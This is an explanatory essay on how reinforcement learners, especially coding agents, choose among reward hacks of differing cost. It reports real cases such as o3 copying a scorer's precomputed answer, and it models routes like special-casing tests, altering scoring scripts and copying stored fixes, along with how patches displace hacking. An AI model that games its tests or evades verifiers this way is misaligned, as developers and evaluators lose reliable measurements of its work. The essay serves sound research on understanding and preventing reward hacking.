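# How learners choose among reward hacks that differ in cost

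## What is reward hacking, and what does an exploit cost?

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measured objective in a way its designers did not intend. Some researchers call much the same thing "specification gaming." The term "reward hacking" comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program acts and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the program's policy, its rule for choosing actions, in small steps toward whatever earned more reward. According to *Background*, a page on cheating in AI evaluations from NIST, the US standards agency, developers of large language models began to run into reward hacking when they turned to reinforcement learning to teach programming and other complex tasks.

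Designers have a true objective, which is what they want, but they reward a proxy, which is what they can measure. Often they cannot avoid using a proxy. In NetHack, a dungeon game used to test learning agents, winning is so rare that a reward for winning alone teaches an agent nothing. Researchers therefore usually train on the game's score, and many high-scoring entries to a 2021 competition just stayed on the early levels killing monsters, as Dharna, Lu and colleagues recount in *AI Finds A Way* (2026). The general principle is known as Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, but FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart’s Law* attributes this wording to Strathern (1997).

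The best-known case of reward hacking dates from 2016, when researchers trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. They used the game's own score as the reward, assuming that a high score meant a good race. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there without finishing the race, catching fire and ramming other boats. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

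In a newer case, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked OpenAI's language model o3 to write a fast routine for a graphics processor. A scoring program would time the routine and compare its output with a known correct answer. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), o3 wrote code that searched the running program for the answer the scorer had already computed, and returned that. The code also disabled the synchronisation step that the timing depended on, so the routine appeared to take almost no time.

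### A coding agent and its routes to a reward

Much of the recent research on reward hacking concerns programming, so our running example is a coding agent. Suppose a language model can read files, edit them and run commands. It receives a repository (a project's code and its history) and a bug report. It earns a reward of 1 if its program passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise. The true objective is a program without the bug, and the test result is the proxy for it.

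Real training environments look much like this. Developers usually take a bug already fixed in a public project, restore the repository to its state before the fix, and reward the agent when tests that used to fail now pass, as Gui explains in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026). They normally hide those tests, but the example leaves them visible to give the agent another way to earn the reward.

The agent has four ways to earn its reward. It can fix the bug. It can write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, but fails on anything else (special-casing). It can alter the scoring script (tampering). Or it can find and copy a stored answer, such as the original human fix left in the project's history (copying). The last three are exploit routes, which are specific ways to raise the proxy without doing the intended task. The hack rate is the share of attempts in which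 the agent uses one.

Evaluators have seen models try all of these. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations* lists what its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found when it searched its old logs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that had 498 real bug fixes in that run. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five tasks by fitting its code to the tests, and in one transcript it commented out the failing assertion. On two tasks, o3 looked up a newer version of the library and read the fix. Five models edited test files. Successful cheating was rare. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, gives a lower bound of a few tenths of a percent of the logs for this benchmark, compared with 4.8 percent on a test of software attacks.

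Copying a fix is hard to classify because the copied code may be good and useful to a customer. The objection in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, is that copying earns the reward without showing that the agent could work out the repair from the bug report. Whether copying counts as a hack therefore depends on what the designers intended. NIST takes the same view of evaluations, where a breach of the evaluator's intent spoils the measurement regardless of what the model understood. The line is not sharp, since Gui counts remembering the fix from training data as honest work, but searching the repository's raw storage for the same fix as a serious hack.

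Whatever computes the score is a verifier. The visible tests are a weak verifier: cheap enough to run on every attempt, and open to gaming. A strong verifier, for instance an experienced engineer who reads the patch and tries it on fresh inputs, is more reliable but costs too much to use every time. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, got round the expense with a toy problem, an arithmetic puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. One file holds the puzzle, another holds the test, and the model can rewrite both. The proxy reward is 1 when the test file reports success. The true reward is 1 when the model's expression really reaches the original target under the original rules. A hack is then any attempt with

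R_proxy = 1 and R_true = 0.

This is exact but slightly too narrow for the coding agent, because a copied fix that works scores 1 on both. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) handles this case by recording correctness and exploitation separately, and by judging exploitation partly from logs of what the agent read and changed.

Many tasks, such as writing a polite reply, can't be scored with unit tests, so developers often score them with another model, called a reward model. This proxy still differs from the true objective. METR expects a similar failure with reward models, in which training favours answers that convince the model over answers that do what the user asked.

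### What a route can cost

An exploit can be cheap or expensive in several senses, and they come apart in practice.

Discovery cost is the search or luck needed before a learner first tries a route. One NetHack task asks the agent to reach a character called the Oracle, found between the fourth and ninth levels of the dungeon. An agent trained by Klissarov and colleagues reached an unprecedented 40 percent success rate, mostly without going down there. It stayed on the first level, hunted a monster called the yellow mold, and ate it. This causes hallucinations that make every monster on the screen keep changing its appearance. Eventually one of them looked like the Oracle, and the success check counted it as the Oracle. Earlier algorithms trained in the same environment never found this exploit. Dharna and colleagues report the researchers' guess that a better exploration method exposed the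 agent to rarer parts of the game.

How hard an exploit is to discover is a poor guide to how much reward it yields afterwards. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the two separately. It uses the training step at which hacking begins to indicate how discoverable an exploit is, and the later growth in proxy reward to indicate how far the model can exploit it. Hacking began between step 68 and step 478, depending on which bias the scoring contained.

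Execution cost is the effort, steps, computation or forgone reward that a known route requires each time. One of Thaman's tasks gives an agent a 50-megabyte log and asks for the identifiers matching certain conditions. The honest path takes about eight tool calls. In one run, o3 used two. It listed the directory, noticed a metadata file that already held the identifiers, and copied them. Forgone reward is a less obvious cost. In Minecraft, an agent learned to trigger the reward for making an item through a menu glitch that left it with no usable item. It collected the reward at once, but without a real crafting table it could not make the tools that would have earned more later.

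Expected penalty is the probability that a check catches the exploit, times what the learner then loses. In the training that *MiMo-V2.6* describes, a grading model inspects attempts and sets the reward to zero when it confirms a hack. If such a grader caught three hacks in ten (an invented figure), a hack that passes the tests and would otherwise earn a reward of 1 would face an expected penalty of 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. An exploit can also earn nothing without being penalized. When models edited test files in CAISI's evaluations, the scoring system restored the files before grading, so the edits had no effect.

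Doing the task properly also has a cost, which affects how attractive every exploit is. When Thaman made tasks harder without changing the available exploits, the median honest solution grew from 12 tool calls to 23, and the hack rate rose in all 13 models. The harder versions also had tighter time and memory limits, so the extra steps may not fully explain the increase. Training runs show a similar pattern. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), every run without a monitor learned to hack on a hard set of problems, compared with 60 percent on an easier set.

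For the coding agent, the costs might fall out roughly as follows.

| Route | Discovery | Execution | If a strong verifier looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the bug | None; the task asks for it | High for a hard bug | Nothing to lose |
| Special-case the tests | Low; the tests are in view | Grows with the number of tests | Fails on fresh inputs |
| Alter the scoring script | Low if the script is in view | A few lines | Obvious from the changed file |
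| Copy a stored answer | Low to very high | Almost nothing | The code is sound; only the command log gives it away |

Tampering is easy to think of and easy to do, but it is also the easiest to catch. Copying an existing fix can be harder both to do and to catch. If the fix is on another branch of the repository, the agent can find it with one ordinary command. If the developers have deleted the branch but not purged the underlying data, the agent has to read version-control storage that most engineers never touch, which Gui notes takes specialised knowledge. Once the agent has found the fix, copying it takes the same effort in either case. The discovery cost is also mostly incurred once, because an agent that has learned where answers tend to be can look there on the next task, whereas the execution cost recurs every time. An optimiser that could compare every route would subtract these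 costs from each route's reward, but not everything called a "learner" makes that comparison.

### Three kinds of chooser

Training reinforces actions based on the rewards they have already earned. In a common method, which Xiaomi used, the model makes 16 attempts at the same task, and training makes the actions in each attempt more or less likely according to its advantage, which is the attempt's reward minus the group's average. Suppose the bug is hard, one attempt copies a stored answer and passes, and the other 15 fail. The average is 1/16, so the copying attempt has an advantage of about +0.94 and each failure about −0.06. Training then strengthens copying, just as it would have strengthened a real fix. If none of the 16 attempts had looked for the stored answer, every reward would be 0 and training would have nothing to strengthen, even though copying would have passed. If the other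 15 had passed honestly, every advantage would be 0 and training would not strengthen copying. Hitting the targets once or twice by accident was enough for the boat in the lagoon to start learning its exploit, even with no understanding of what a race is for.

Unlike a model in training, a finished model earns no reward for its score on an evaluation, as METR points out; its behavior there is evidence of what it learned in training. But it can reason before it acts. In one of Gui's transcripts, a DeepSeek model working on a Linux bug wrote that benchmarks often reset a repository and might leave the fix inside. It searched the branches, the raw storage, the network and the file system, found nothing, and went back to planning a repair. Models can often also identify when a plan is not what the user wants. METR asked o3 ten times whether its trick with the precomputed answer fitted the user's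 intention, and it answered "no" every time.

It is harder to say how much calculation lies behind such behaviour. Gui had removed the later history from the repositories, so there was no answer to find, but nearly every model still searched for one. Gui attributes this to a shortcut the models learned in training environments that did leak answers. That is plausible, but Gui inferred it from the transcripts and did not observe the training. If it is right, a finished model may repeat a hack it discovered during training, without having to discover it again. The tendency also varies between models, and findings about it date quickly. Gui judged none of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts on the twenty tasks to be a hack, and *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays a December report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to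 cheat on complex tasks.

The developer also chooses among exploits, and has the most room to plan. A company that picks its model's training data can tune the model to a benchmark that customers will use to compare models. It can weigh the higher rank against the price of the extra training and the embarrassment if outsiders notice.

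## Which route should an optimiser take when it can compare them all?

Suppose the coding agent knows all four routes in advance, what each one costs and how often a check catches it, and takes the one with the highest expected reward after costs. No real learner has this much information, but the case is a useful benchmark because it separates the effect of the costs from the effect of which routes the agent happens to discover in training.

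Let R be the reward for passing, k a route's execution cost, p the probability that a check catches the exploit, and F a fine on top of the lost reward. An exploit route's expected payoff is

U = (1 − p)R − k − pF.

This equals R − k − p(R + F), where p(R + F) is the expected penalty. Honest work runs no risk of detection but can fail, so its payoff is its chance of success times R, minus its cost. The optimiser takes the route with the highest U.

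That route is not necessarily the one with the lowest cost. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, explains the spread of padding and deferential formatting by cost: these features take less effort to produce than better reasoning, so the optimiser shifts toward them. This explanation works if both ways of raising the score earn the same reward and are equally safe, because then only k differs in the formula. A much safer route can be worth a higher cost.

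### A worked example

In this example, R = 1, F = 0, and the other values are invented. The 0.40 for copying is the effort of searching each new repository's storage for the fix. The agent already knows that fixes can be found there.

| Route | Chance of keeping the reward | Execution cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the bug | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Special-case the tests | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
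| Alter the scoring script | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Copy a stored answer | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Tampering with the script is the best route, even though special-casing takes only a third of the effort. Compared with special-casing, tampering takes 0.10 more effort but lowers the expected penalty by 0.20. Copying would lower the penalty by only another 0.05, and it would take a further 0.25 in effort.

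If the developers make the scoring script read-only, the agent switches to special-casing, loses 0.10 of payoff, and still hacks every time. If they then test more programs on fresh inputs, the detection rate for special-casing rises from 0.3 to 0.5, its payoff drops to 0.45, and the agent switches to copying. After both repairs, the agent still hasn't fixed a bug. With tampering blocked, honest work has the highest payoff only when checks catch more than 65 percent of special-casing and more than 30 percent of copying.

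Improving the honest route makes every exploit less attractive by comparison. If the developers have closed only tampering, and easier bugs or a more capable model then raise the honest success rate to 0.9, honest work yields 0.70 and beats special-casing, which yields 0.65. Tampering would still have yielded more, at 0.75, so closing it mattered too.

This assumes that the agent commits to one route per attempt. Since it can see the tests, it could also try an honest repair first and special-case only if the repair fails. At a success rate of 0.9, this plan yields 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.765, which is better than honest work alone. The agent would then hack on the one task in ten that it cannot solve. At the original success rate of 0.5, the same plan yields 0.625, slightly less than special-casing straight away.

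### Displacement

Criminologists and economists call this movement from a closed route to an open one displacement. Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, studied it among importers avoiding customs duty in the Philippines. The government required goods from certain countries to be inspected before departure but exempted shipments worth less than $5,000, so importers split or undervalued their shipments to qualify. In 1990 the government cut the limit to $2,500 and then to $500. Importers used the exemption less but moved goods into duty-exempt export zones instead. Using imports from countries outside the inspection programme as a comparison group, Yang estimated that this shift came to 2.7 percent of all imports from the inspected countries, and could not reject the hypothesis that total avoidance had stayed the same.

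Yang's model also implies that importers with more duty at stake are more likely to switch methods. Each method has a fixed cost, such as setting up a front company, and a variable cost that rises with the share of goods smuggled. A method with a high fixed cost and a low variable cost is worth using only if enough duty is at stake. Consistent with this, displacement was larger for goods with higher tariffs and larger import volumes. An importer forced onto a method with a high fixed cost and a low variable cost may even smuggle more than before.

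The coding agent could face the same choice. An exploit that seems to take too much work on a single task may be the best one over a long training run. Suppose 0.35 of copying's 0.40 cost went into writing a search program that works on any repository. Copying's payoff is 0.55 over one task, but its average payoff exceeds tampering's 0.75 from the third task onward.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a coding model that could hack its tests by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, by making the program exit early, or by planting a configuration file that the testing software loads. At about step 180, when the hack rate was 0.40, they copied the model and continued training with two of the three exploits patched, without telling the model. Sixty steps later, the remaining exploit had a hack rate between 0.49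 and 0.61, depending on which one they had left open, and made up 85 to 91 percent of all hacks. With nothing patched, the hack rate levelled off near 0.65, so patching two of the three exploits prevented little hacking. When they instead rewarded the model on a complete set of tests, the hack rate fell to 0.03.

In that run the researchers chose the list of exploits. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) did not fix a list in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They trained a model to propose profitable strategies under simulated regulations, some of them reconstructed from real rules with later amendments removed. Each time a strategy exploited a loophole, the system added a rule against it to the model's instructions, and any later plan that broke the rule received no reward. The search moved on to subtler loopholes and did not settle.

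Even a single programming task can offer several exploits. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent must set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed it by installing empty packages with the right names, by starting a dummy process with the expected label, and by replacing the command that reports the resolutions with a script that prints them. Checking that the command is genuine stops only the third exploit.

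Displacement is not always so complete. Yang notes that most earlier studies of crime found little or none. Thaman hardened a set of agent tasks with randomised intermediate outputs, verification of each step, protected scoring files and restricted file access. Across 13 models, the hack rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while task success only fell from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. The most effective single measure cut hacking by 41.5 percent, and all of them together cut it by 87.7 percent, which is consistent with each measure closing some routes and leaving others open. The models already worked honestly on most attempts, so honest work was probably their next-best route. They were also not trained on the hardened tasks, so they could not learn new exploits that way.

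### Why real choices shift gradually

A perfect optimiser changes its behaviour abruptly. Tampering and special-casing both yield 0.65 when the probability of detecting tampering is 0.20. If that probability rose gradually from 0.10, the agent would tamper every time until it reached 0.20, and never above that.

Noisy choices behave differently. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, surveys models in which the chooser adds a random error to the value of each option and then picks the highest. When the errors are independent and follow a particular distribution, the probability of choosing route i is

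P(i) = exp(θU_i) / Σ_j exp(θU_j),

with the sum running over all the routes. The number θ measures precision. *Computational Models of Human Decision-Making with Application to the Internet of Everything* (2020) gives its limits: at θ = 0 the chooser picks at random, and as θ grows it comes close to always picking the best option. Small differences in payoff produce more mistakes than large ones.

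With θ = 10, the agent in the worked example tampers on 66 percent of attempts, special-cases on 24 percent, copies on 9 percent and works honestly on about 1 percent. Raising tampering's detection probability from 0.19 to 0.21 lowers its share from 44 to 39 percent, whereas a perfect optimiser would switch from always tampering to never tampering. A small increase in detection therefore reduces the use of an exploit somewhat even well before the ranking changes, and the agent still uses the exploit at a low rate well after the change.

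Differences between tasks can produce the same average behaviour as noise in the chooser. McFadden points out that one person with randomly varying tastes is formally equivalent to a population of people whose tastes differ but stay fixed. Programming tasks vary too, because scoring scripts are easier to alter in some repositories than in others. A precise optimiser could therefore switch abruptly on each task and still show a smooth change in its average hack rate.

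This formula also predicts that removing one option leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. If the developers block tampering, special-casing rises to 72 percent and copying to 26 percent, still about 2.7 to 1, while honest work reaches only 2 percent. McFadden shows that this prediction fails when two options are near-duplicates. Suppose people choose a pony and a bicycle equally often, and someone offers a second bicycle in another colour. The formula predicts that each will be chosen a third of the time, but in practice people still choose the pony half the time and split the other half between the bicycles. Exploits can be near-duplicates too. If the developers protect one scoring file but leave a similar one writable, most of the attempts that would have targeted the first file will probably move to the second, and few will turn into honest work.

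### When the agent can divide its effort

So far the agent has chosen one route per attempt, but gaming is often a matter of degree. An agent can fix a bug and still neglect the error handling that no test covers. The standard economic treatment of this problem is *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991). Its leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

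In the model, the agent chooses how much effort to put into each task, at a private cost that depends on all the efforts together. The employer observes some of the results, usually with noise, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus per unit of measured performance. The agent raises effort on the measured task until the cost of a little more effort equals the extra bonus it earns. If effort on one task makes effort on the other more costly, the tasks are substitutes, and a larger bonus draws effort away from whatever the employer cannot measure.

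The best bonus takes this loss into account. With one measured task, one unmeasured task and no noise in the measurement, it is

bonus = B1 − B2 × (C12 / C22).

B1 is the value to the employer of a little more measured effort, and B2 is the value of a little more unmeasured effort. The ratio C12/C22, from the agent's cost function, is the unmeasured effort lost for each extra unit of measured effort. If B1 is 1, B2 is 1.5 and each extra unit of measured effort reduces unmeasured effort by 0.6 units, the best bonus is 1 − (1.5 × 0.6) = 0.1. An employer who ignored the unmeasured task would set it at 1. Noise in the measurement lowers the best bonus further if the agent dislikes risk.

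When an employer can measure only part of a job, the best bonus is sometimes zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a home contractor who can be measured on finishing by the deadline but not on care and courtesy, when a job done without care is worth nothing. If the two kinds of effort compete one for one, any bonus for speed moves all the effort to speed and makes the job worthless, so a fixed wage does better. This result depends on their stated assumption that people do some work willingly without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks. The assumption fails for a policy trained from scratch on a score alone, but it may partly hold for a language model that already followed instructions before reinforcement learning.

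Rewarding one task can also improve performance on another. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes tasks as complements when effort on one lowers the marginal cost of effort on the other. For example, an agent that has to understand a program to pass its tests may then find it easier to write good documentation, in which case rewarding it for passing the tests improves both.

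Holmstrom and Milgrom also allow for outright exploits, which raise a measure without giving the employer anything it wants. Manipulating accounts is one example. They also mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a statewide test. The bonus that moves lesson time toward the test also makes handing out the answers more attractive.

### A distortion index for AI

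Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI. An output has N qualities, such as accuracy, readability and security, and the evaluation measures only K of them. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort among all N, with diminishing returns on each. Quality i is worth w to the designers and carries weight r in the score. The agent behaves as if the quality had the weight

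λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation measures it, and (1 − λ)w if not.

The parameter λ, which ranges from 0 to 1, describes how far the score drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to the designers' own aims. The distortion index D is the weight the agent gives a quality divided by its true weight, w. Every unmeasured quality therefore has D = 1 − λ, the lowest possible value.

Suppose the designers care equally about correctness and readability, the score measures only correctness with r = w = 1, and λ is 0.5. The index is then 1 for correctness and 0.5 for readability. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent spends 80 percent of its effort on correctness and 20 percent on readability. The output's total value is about 5 percent lower than with the even split the designers would have wanted.

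Wang and Huang prove that every unmeasured quality receives less effort than the designers would choose, provided that every quality receives some effort to begin with and the evaluation measures at least one. The proof assumes a fixed budget and a score that leaves something out, but it doesn't require the agent to be deceitful. Wang and Huang also suggest calculating D before deployment, by estimating r from the reward model's gradients and asking experts for w. For instance, if a reward model gives more weight to pleasing the user than the designers do, a high D would indicate a risk of flattery.

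The index is harder to interpret than they suggest. They take D above 1 to mean that the agent puts too much effort into a quality, but with a fixed budget, that depends on how the quality's D compares with the others'. If three equally valuable qualities have D of 3, 1.1 and 0.5, the agent gives them 86, 12 and 2 percent of its effort under the same square-root rule. The middle quality gets far less than its ideal one-third share, even though its D is above 1. The claim that a higher D means more effort also fails when the qualities differ in true value, because the agent may put more effort into an important unmeasured quality than into a trivial measured one.

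*reward-lens* (2026), a library for inspecting reward models, cites Wang and Huang's distortion index but calculates its own from how well a set of test probes covers each quality. Its formula leaves out λ and the weights, and a high value indicates a neglected quality, whereas in Wang and Huang's index a low value does.

### Does evaluation coverage fall as tools multiply?

Wang and Huang claim that the measured share of qualities, K/N, can fall toward zero as an agent gains tools. Each new tool can be used well or badly, and so can each combination of tools, as when an agent passes the output of a search to a program that expects another format. They assume that a fixed share of all pairs of tools interact and that each interacting pair adds at least one quality, so the number of qualities grows with the square of the number of tools. Their result follows if the evaluation budget grows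 more slowly than that and checking each quality uses at least some minimum amount of the budget.

If one in ten pairs of tools interacts and the evaluators add one check per tool, coverage falls from 69 percent with 10 tools to 17 percent with 100 and 2 percent with 1,000.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that a fixed share of tool pairs interact. Wang and Huang defend it by saying that if no tools interacted, combining them would be pointless. That rules out a share of zero, but the share could still shrink as the toolbox grows. If each tool interacts with five others regardless of the toolbox's size, the number of qualities grows only in proportion to the number of tools, and one check per tool always covers 29 percent of the qualities. Software engineers often design systems so that most parts do not depend on each other, although an agent that can pipe any output into any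 command faces fewer limits on which tools can interact.

The cost assumption is also questionable. Zhong and colleagues let fixes spread between tasks that share the same scoring code, and one task's final verifier consisted entirely of defences written for other tasks. This sharing reduces the work needed for each additional check, but only where tasks have scoring code in common. A fault specific to one pair of tools would still need its own check.

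An evaluator might also check the final result instead of listing the combinations. Wang and Huang reply that a single overall score covers only one dimension, however complex the model that produces it. This does not fit their own model, in which the agent always maximises a single weighted sum, and the result depends on how many qualities affect that sum and by how much. A test of whether the repaired program works for its users can detect a bad hand-off between two tools even if nobody listed that pair. The weights are hard to get right in practice, since a score that reflects every quality may still give polish too much weight.

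Even if coverage falls toward zero, hacking need not keep getting worse. The index for an unmeasured quality stays at 1 − λ whatever the coverage. If the evaluation measures nothing, the agent's weights are all (1 − λ)w, in the same proportions as the true ones, so it divides its effort exactly as the designers would wish. The loss therefore cannot keep rising all the way to zero coverage. With equally valuable qualities, r = w, λ = 0.5 and the square-root rule, it peaks at about 6 percent of the ideal value when the evaluation covers a third of the qualities, and shrinks to 3.5 percent at a tenth. If the score's total weight instead stays the same and concentrates on the few qualities still measured, the loss grows as coverage falls, reaching about 45 percent at one-tenth coverage. Wang and Huang's assumptions do not settle which of these happens as an agent gains tools.

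Their prediction could be tested by giving the same model more tools and checking whether the unmeasured qualities of its work decline, but they leave that experiment to future work. The proved results take the evaluation as given, so they cover neglected error handling but not an altered scoring script. For agents that can interfere with their own evaluation, Wang and Huang only conjecture that, because ordinary work brings diminishing returns, an agent beyond some level of capability would gain more by spending part of its effort on weakening the evaluation.

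## Which exploit does training find and reinforce?

The worked example gave the optimiser every route's payoff in advance. Training reinforces only what the model has already tried, so the model can settle on a poor exploit without trying a better one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the coding agent starts out special-casing the tests in one attempt in a hundred and copying a stored answer from the repository's raw storage in one attempt in a million. Copying always earns 1.0. Special-casing earns 0.9 on average, because a check on fresh inputs catches it one time in ten. If the developers run 600 training steps with 512 attempts each, special-casing appears about five times in the first step. Copying has only a 26 percent chance of appearing in the 307,200 attempts of the whole run, assuming its frequency does not change.

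Copying probably becomes rarer during training, because training strengthens special-casing. The incentive to switch also shrinks. At the start almost every attempt fails, so special-casing beats the average reward by nearly 0.9. Once almost every attempt special-cases, the average is about 0.9, and a copying attempt would beat it by only 0.1. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) calls this kind of behaviour "committal". Each update changes which actions the learner samples next, and a learner that nearly always does the same thing rarely sees evidence for anything else.

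Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a small language model in which this selection is easy to see. They first taught it to respond as "Alice" about half the time and as "Bob" the other half. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused questions labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. They then ran reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers, and the model came to respond as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on A questions and fell from 40 percent to zero on B questions, although the two sets contained identical questions. The drop occurred because training had selected Alice's existing behaviour, including her refusals, not because the model had forgotten the answers. Barzdukas and colleagues designed the model to behave this way, so the result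 shows that such selection can happen, but not how much of ordinary training works like this.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual measure of the distance is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which is the average, over the trained model's responses, of the logarithm of how much more likely each response has become. Training then maximises

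expected reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. A short derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the best policy for this objective. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another must gain nothing. Moving probability to a response y gains its reward R(y), less β times the logarithm of how far y's probability has already risen, and this difference has to be equal for all responses. Solving for the probability gives

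π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is the probability of y under the starting model. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory, and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

The same formula can be written as

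π*(y) ∝ exp([R(y) − β ln(1/π₀(y))] / β).

This is the noisy-choice rule from the previous section with precision θ = 1/β and one extra cost. Each response pays β ln(1/π₀), which is large when the starting model would rarely produce it. If many responses use the same exploit and earn the same reward, their starting probabilities can simply be added up, so the formula also applies to whole routes. For the two exploits above it gives:

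| | Copy a stored answer | Special-case the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Starting probability | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| Cost of rarity at β = 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Reward minus cost at β = 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Cost of rarity at β = 0.005 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reward minus cost at β = 0.005 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

At β = 0.05, the best policy special-cases about 1,350 times as often as it copies. At β = 0.005, it copies about 48,500 times as often as it special-cases. The two are equally frequent at β = 0.1/ln(10,000), or about 0.011. A strong penalty therefore protects against a rare exploit like copying only by leaving the model with a common one like special-casing.

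When two responses earn the same reward, the exponential terms cancel and their relative odds stay the same as in the starting model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that lowering β does not raise the relative odds of the rarer one. They focus on variety among good answers, but the point applies equally to exploits. If copying and special-casing both earned a reward of 1.0, the optimum would keep special-casing 10,000 times as common at any β.

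Under this formula, honest work should do well on any bug the model can already fix sometimes. A correct repair that earns 1.0 and starts at a probability of 0.2 beats both exploits at either value of β. However, the formula assumes that training can give any response any probability. A model can learn to special-case every time, but it cannot easily learn to write only correct repairs, because that requires becoming a better programmer. The formula also describes only the end point of training with unlimited time and samples.

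### How long a better exploit takes to overtake

The time needed is easiest to work out for a method called natural policy gradient. In its exact form, each step multiplies the probability of an action by exp(η × its expected reward) and rescales the results to sum to one, as *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) sets out. Here η is the learning rate. The logarithm of the ratio between two routes then changes by η times the difference in their payoffs at every step. A better route that starts out rarer draws level after

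t = ln(initial ratio) / (η × payoff advantage)

steps. In the example the initial ratio is 10,000 and the advantage is 0.1, so with η = 1 copying needs about 92 steps to draw level with special-casing. Special-casing itself needs only about five steps to overtake the failed attempts, because it beats them by 0.9. It is therefore the main behaviour from about step 5 to step 92, and a developer who stopped the run at step 50 would find copying in fewer than 2 percent of attempts.

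Rarity matters less in this formula than the payoff advantage. Making copying ten times rarer adds 23 steps, but halving its advantage adds 92. Without competition from special-casing, even a one-in-a-million exploit would overtake the failed attempts in about 14 steps. A KL penalty with β = 0.005 lengthens the process to about 123 steps, and at β = 0.05 copying never catches up.

This is optimistic for the rare exploit, because the exact method uses every route's true average reward, whether or not the learner has tried it. There is a second problem with the plain policy gradient, the simplest version of the training rule. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that under this rule

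rate of change of ln(p₁/p₂) = p₁a₁ − p₂a₂,

where p is a route's current probability and a is its advantage over the average reward. Since each advantage is multiplied by a probability, common routes get a stronger push. At the start of the example, the push toward special-casing is about 9,000 times as strong as the push toward copying, even though copying pays more. If each route had its own adjustable parameter, copying would need more than a million steps to draw level at the same learning rate of 1.

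Sinha and colleagues conclude that the leading route's gains reinforce themselves until the process is irreversible. This is right when routes earn equal rewards. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that when several routes tie for the best reward, the one that starts ahead keeps increasing its lead. But the conclusion is too strong when rewards differ. As the probability of special-casing approaches 1, its reward becomes the average, so its advantage drops to zero and training stops reinforcing it. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, review a proof that the plain gradient, computed exactly, always reaches the best action eventually. They also show that it does so with high probability when the learner has to rely on samples. *Small steps no more* (2025) strengthens the second result by showing that the learner converges to the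 best policy with probability 1 at any constant learning rate. However, convergence can take a very long time, and developers stop training long before then.

Mei and colleagues found that natural policy gradient converges much faster than the plain gradient when rewards are exact, but can settle permanently on any action, however poor, when rewards are sampled. In their version all rewards are positive, so every action the learner samples becomes more likely, and unlikely actions get an especially large boost. A few early draws of a mediocre action can make it so common that the learner hardly samples anything else. They also prove that, without outside information about which action is best, any method that converges faster than a certain rate risks settling on the wrong one.

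These proofs apply to a simple learner that chooses from a short list of fixed options and receives noiseless rewards. In a language model, all the options share the same parameters, so reinforcing one exploit can make a related one more or less likely. We need experiments to determine whether real training runs behave more like the fast formula or the slow one.

### Measurements of rare exploits

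Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) measured how a hack's starting frequency affects how quickly it spreads. The company asked a one-billion-parameter Llama model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded a different word in each run.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word at the start | Steps until half of stories had it |
|---|---|---|
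| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

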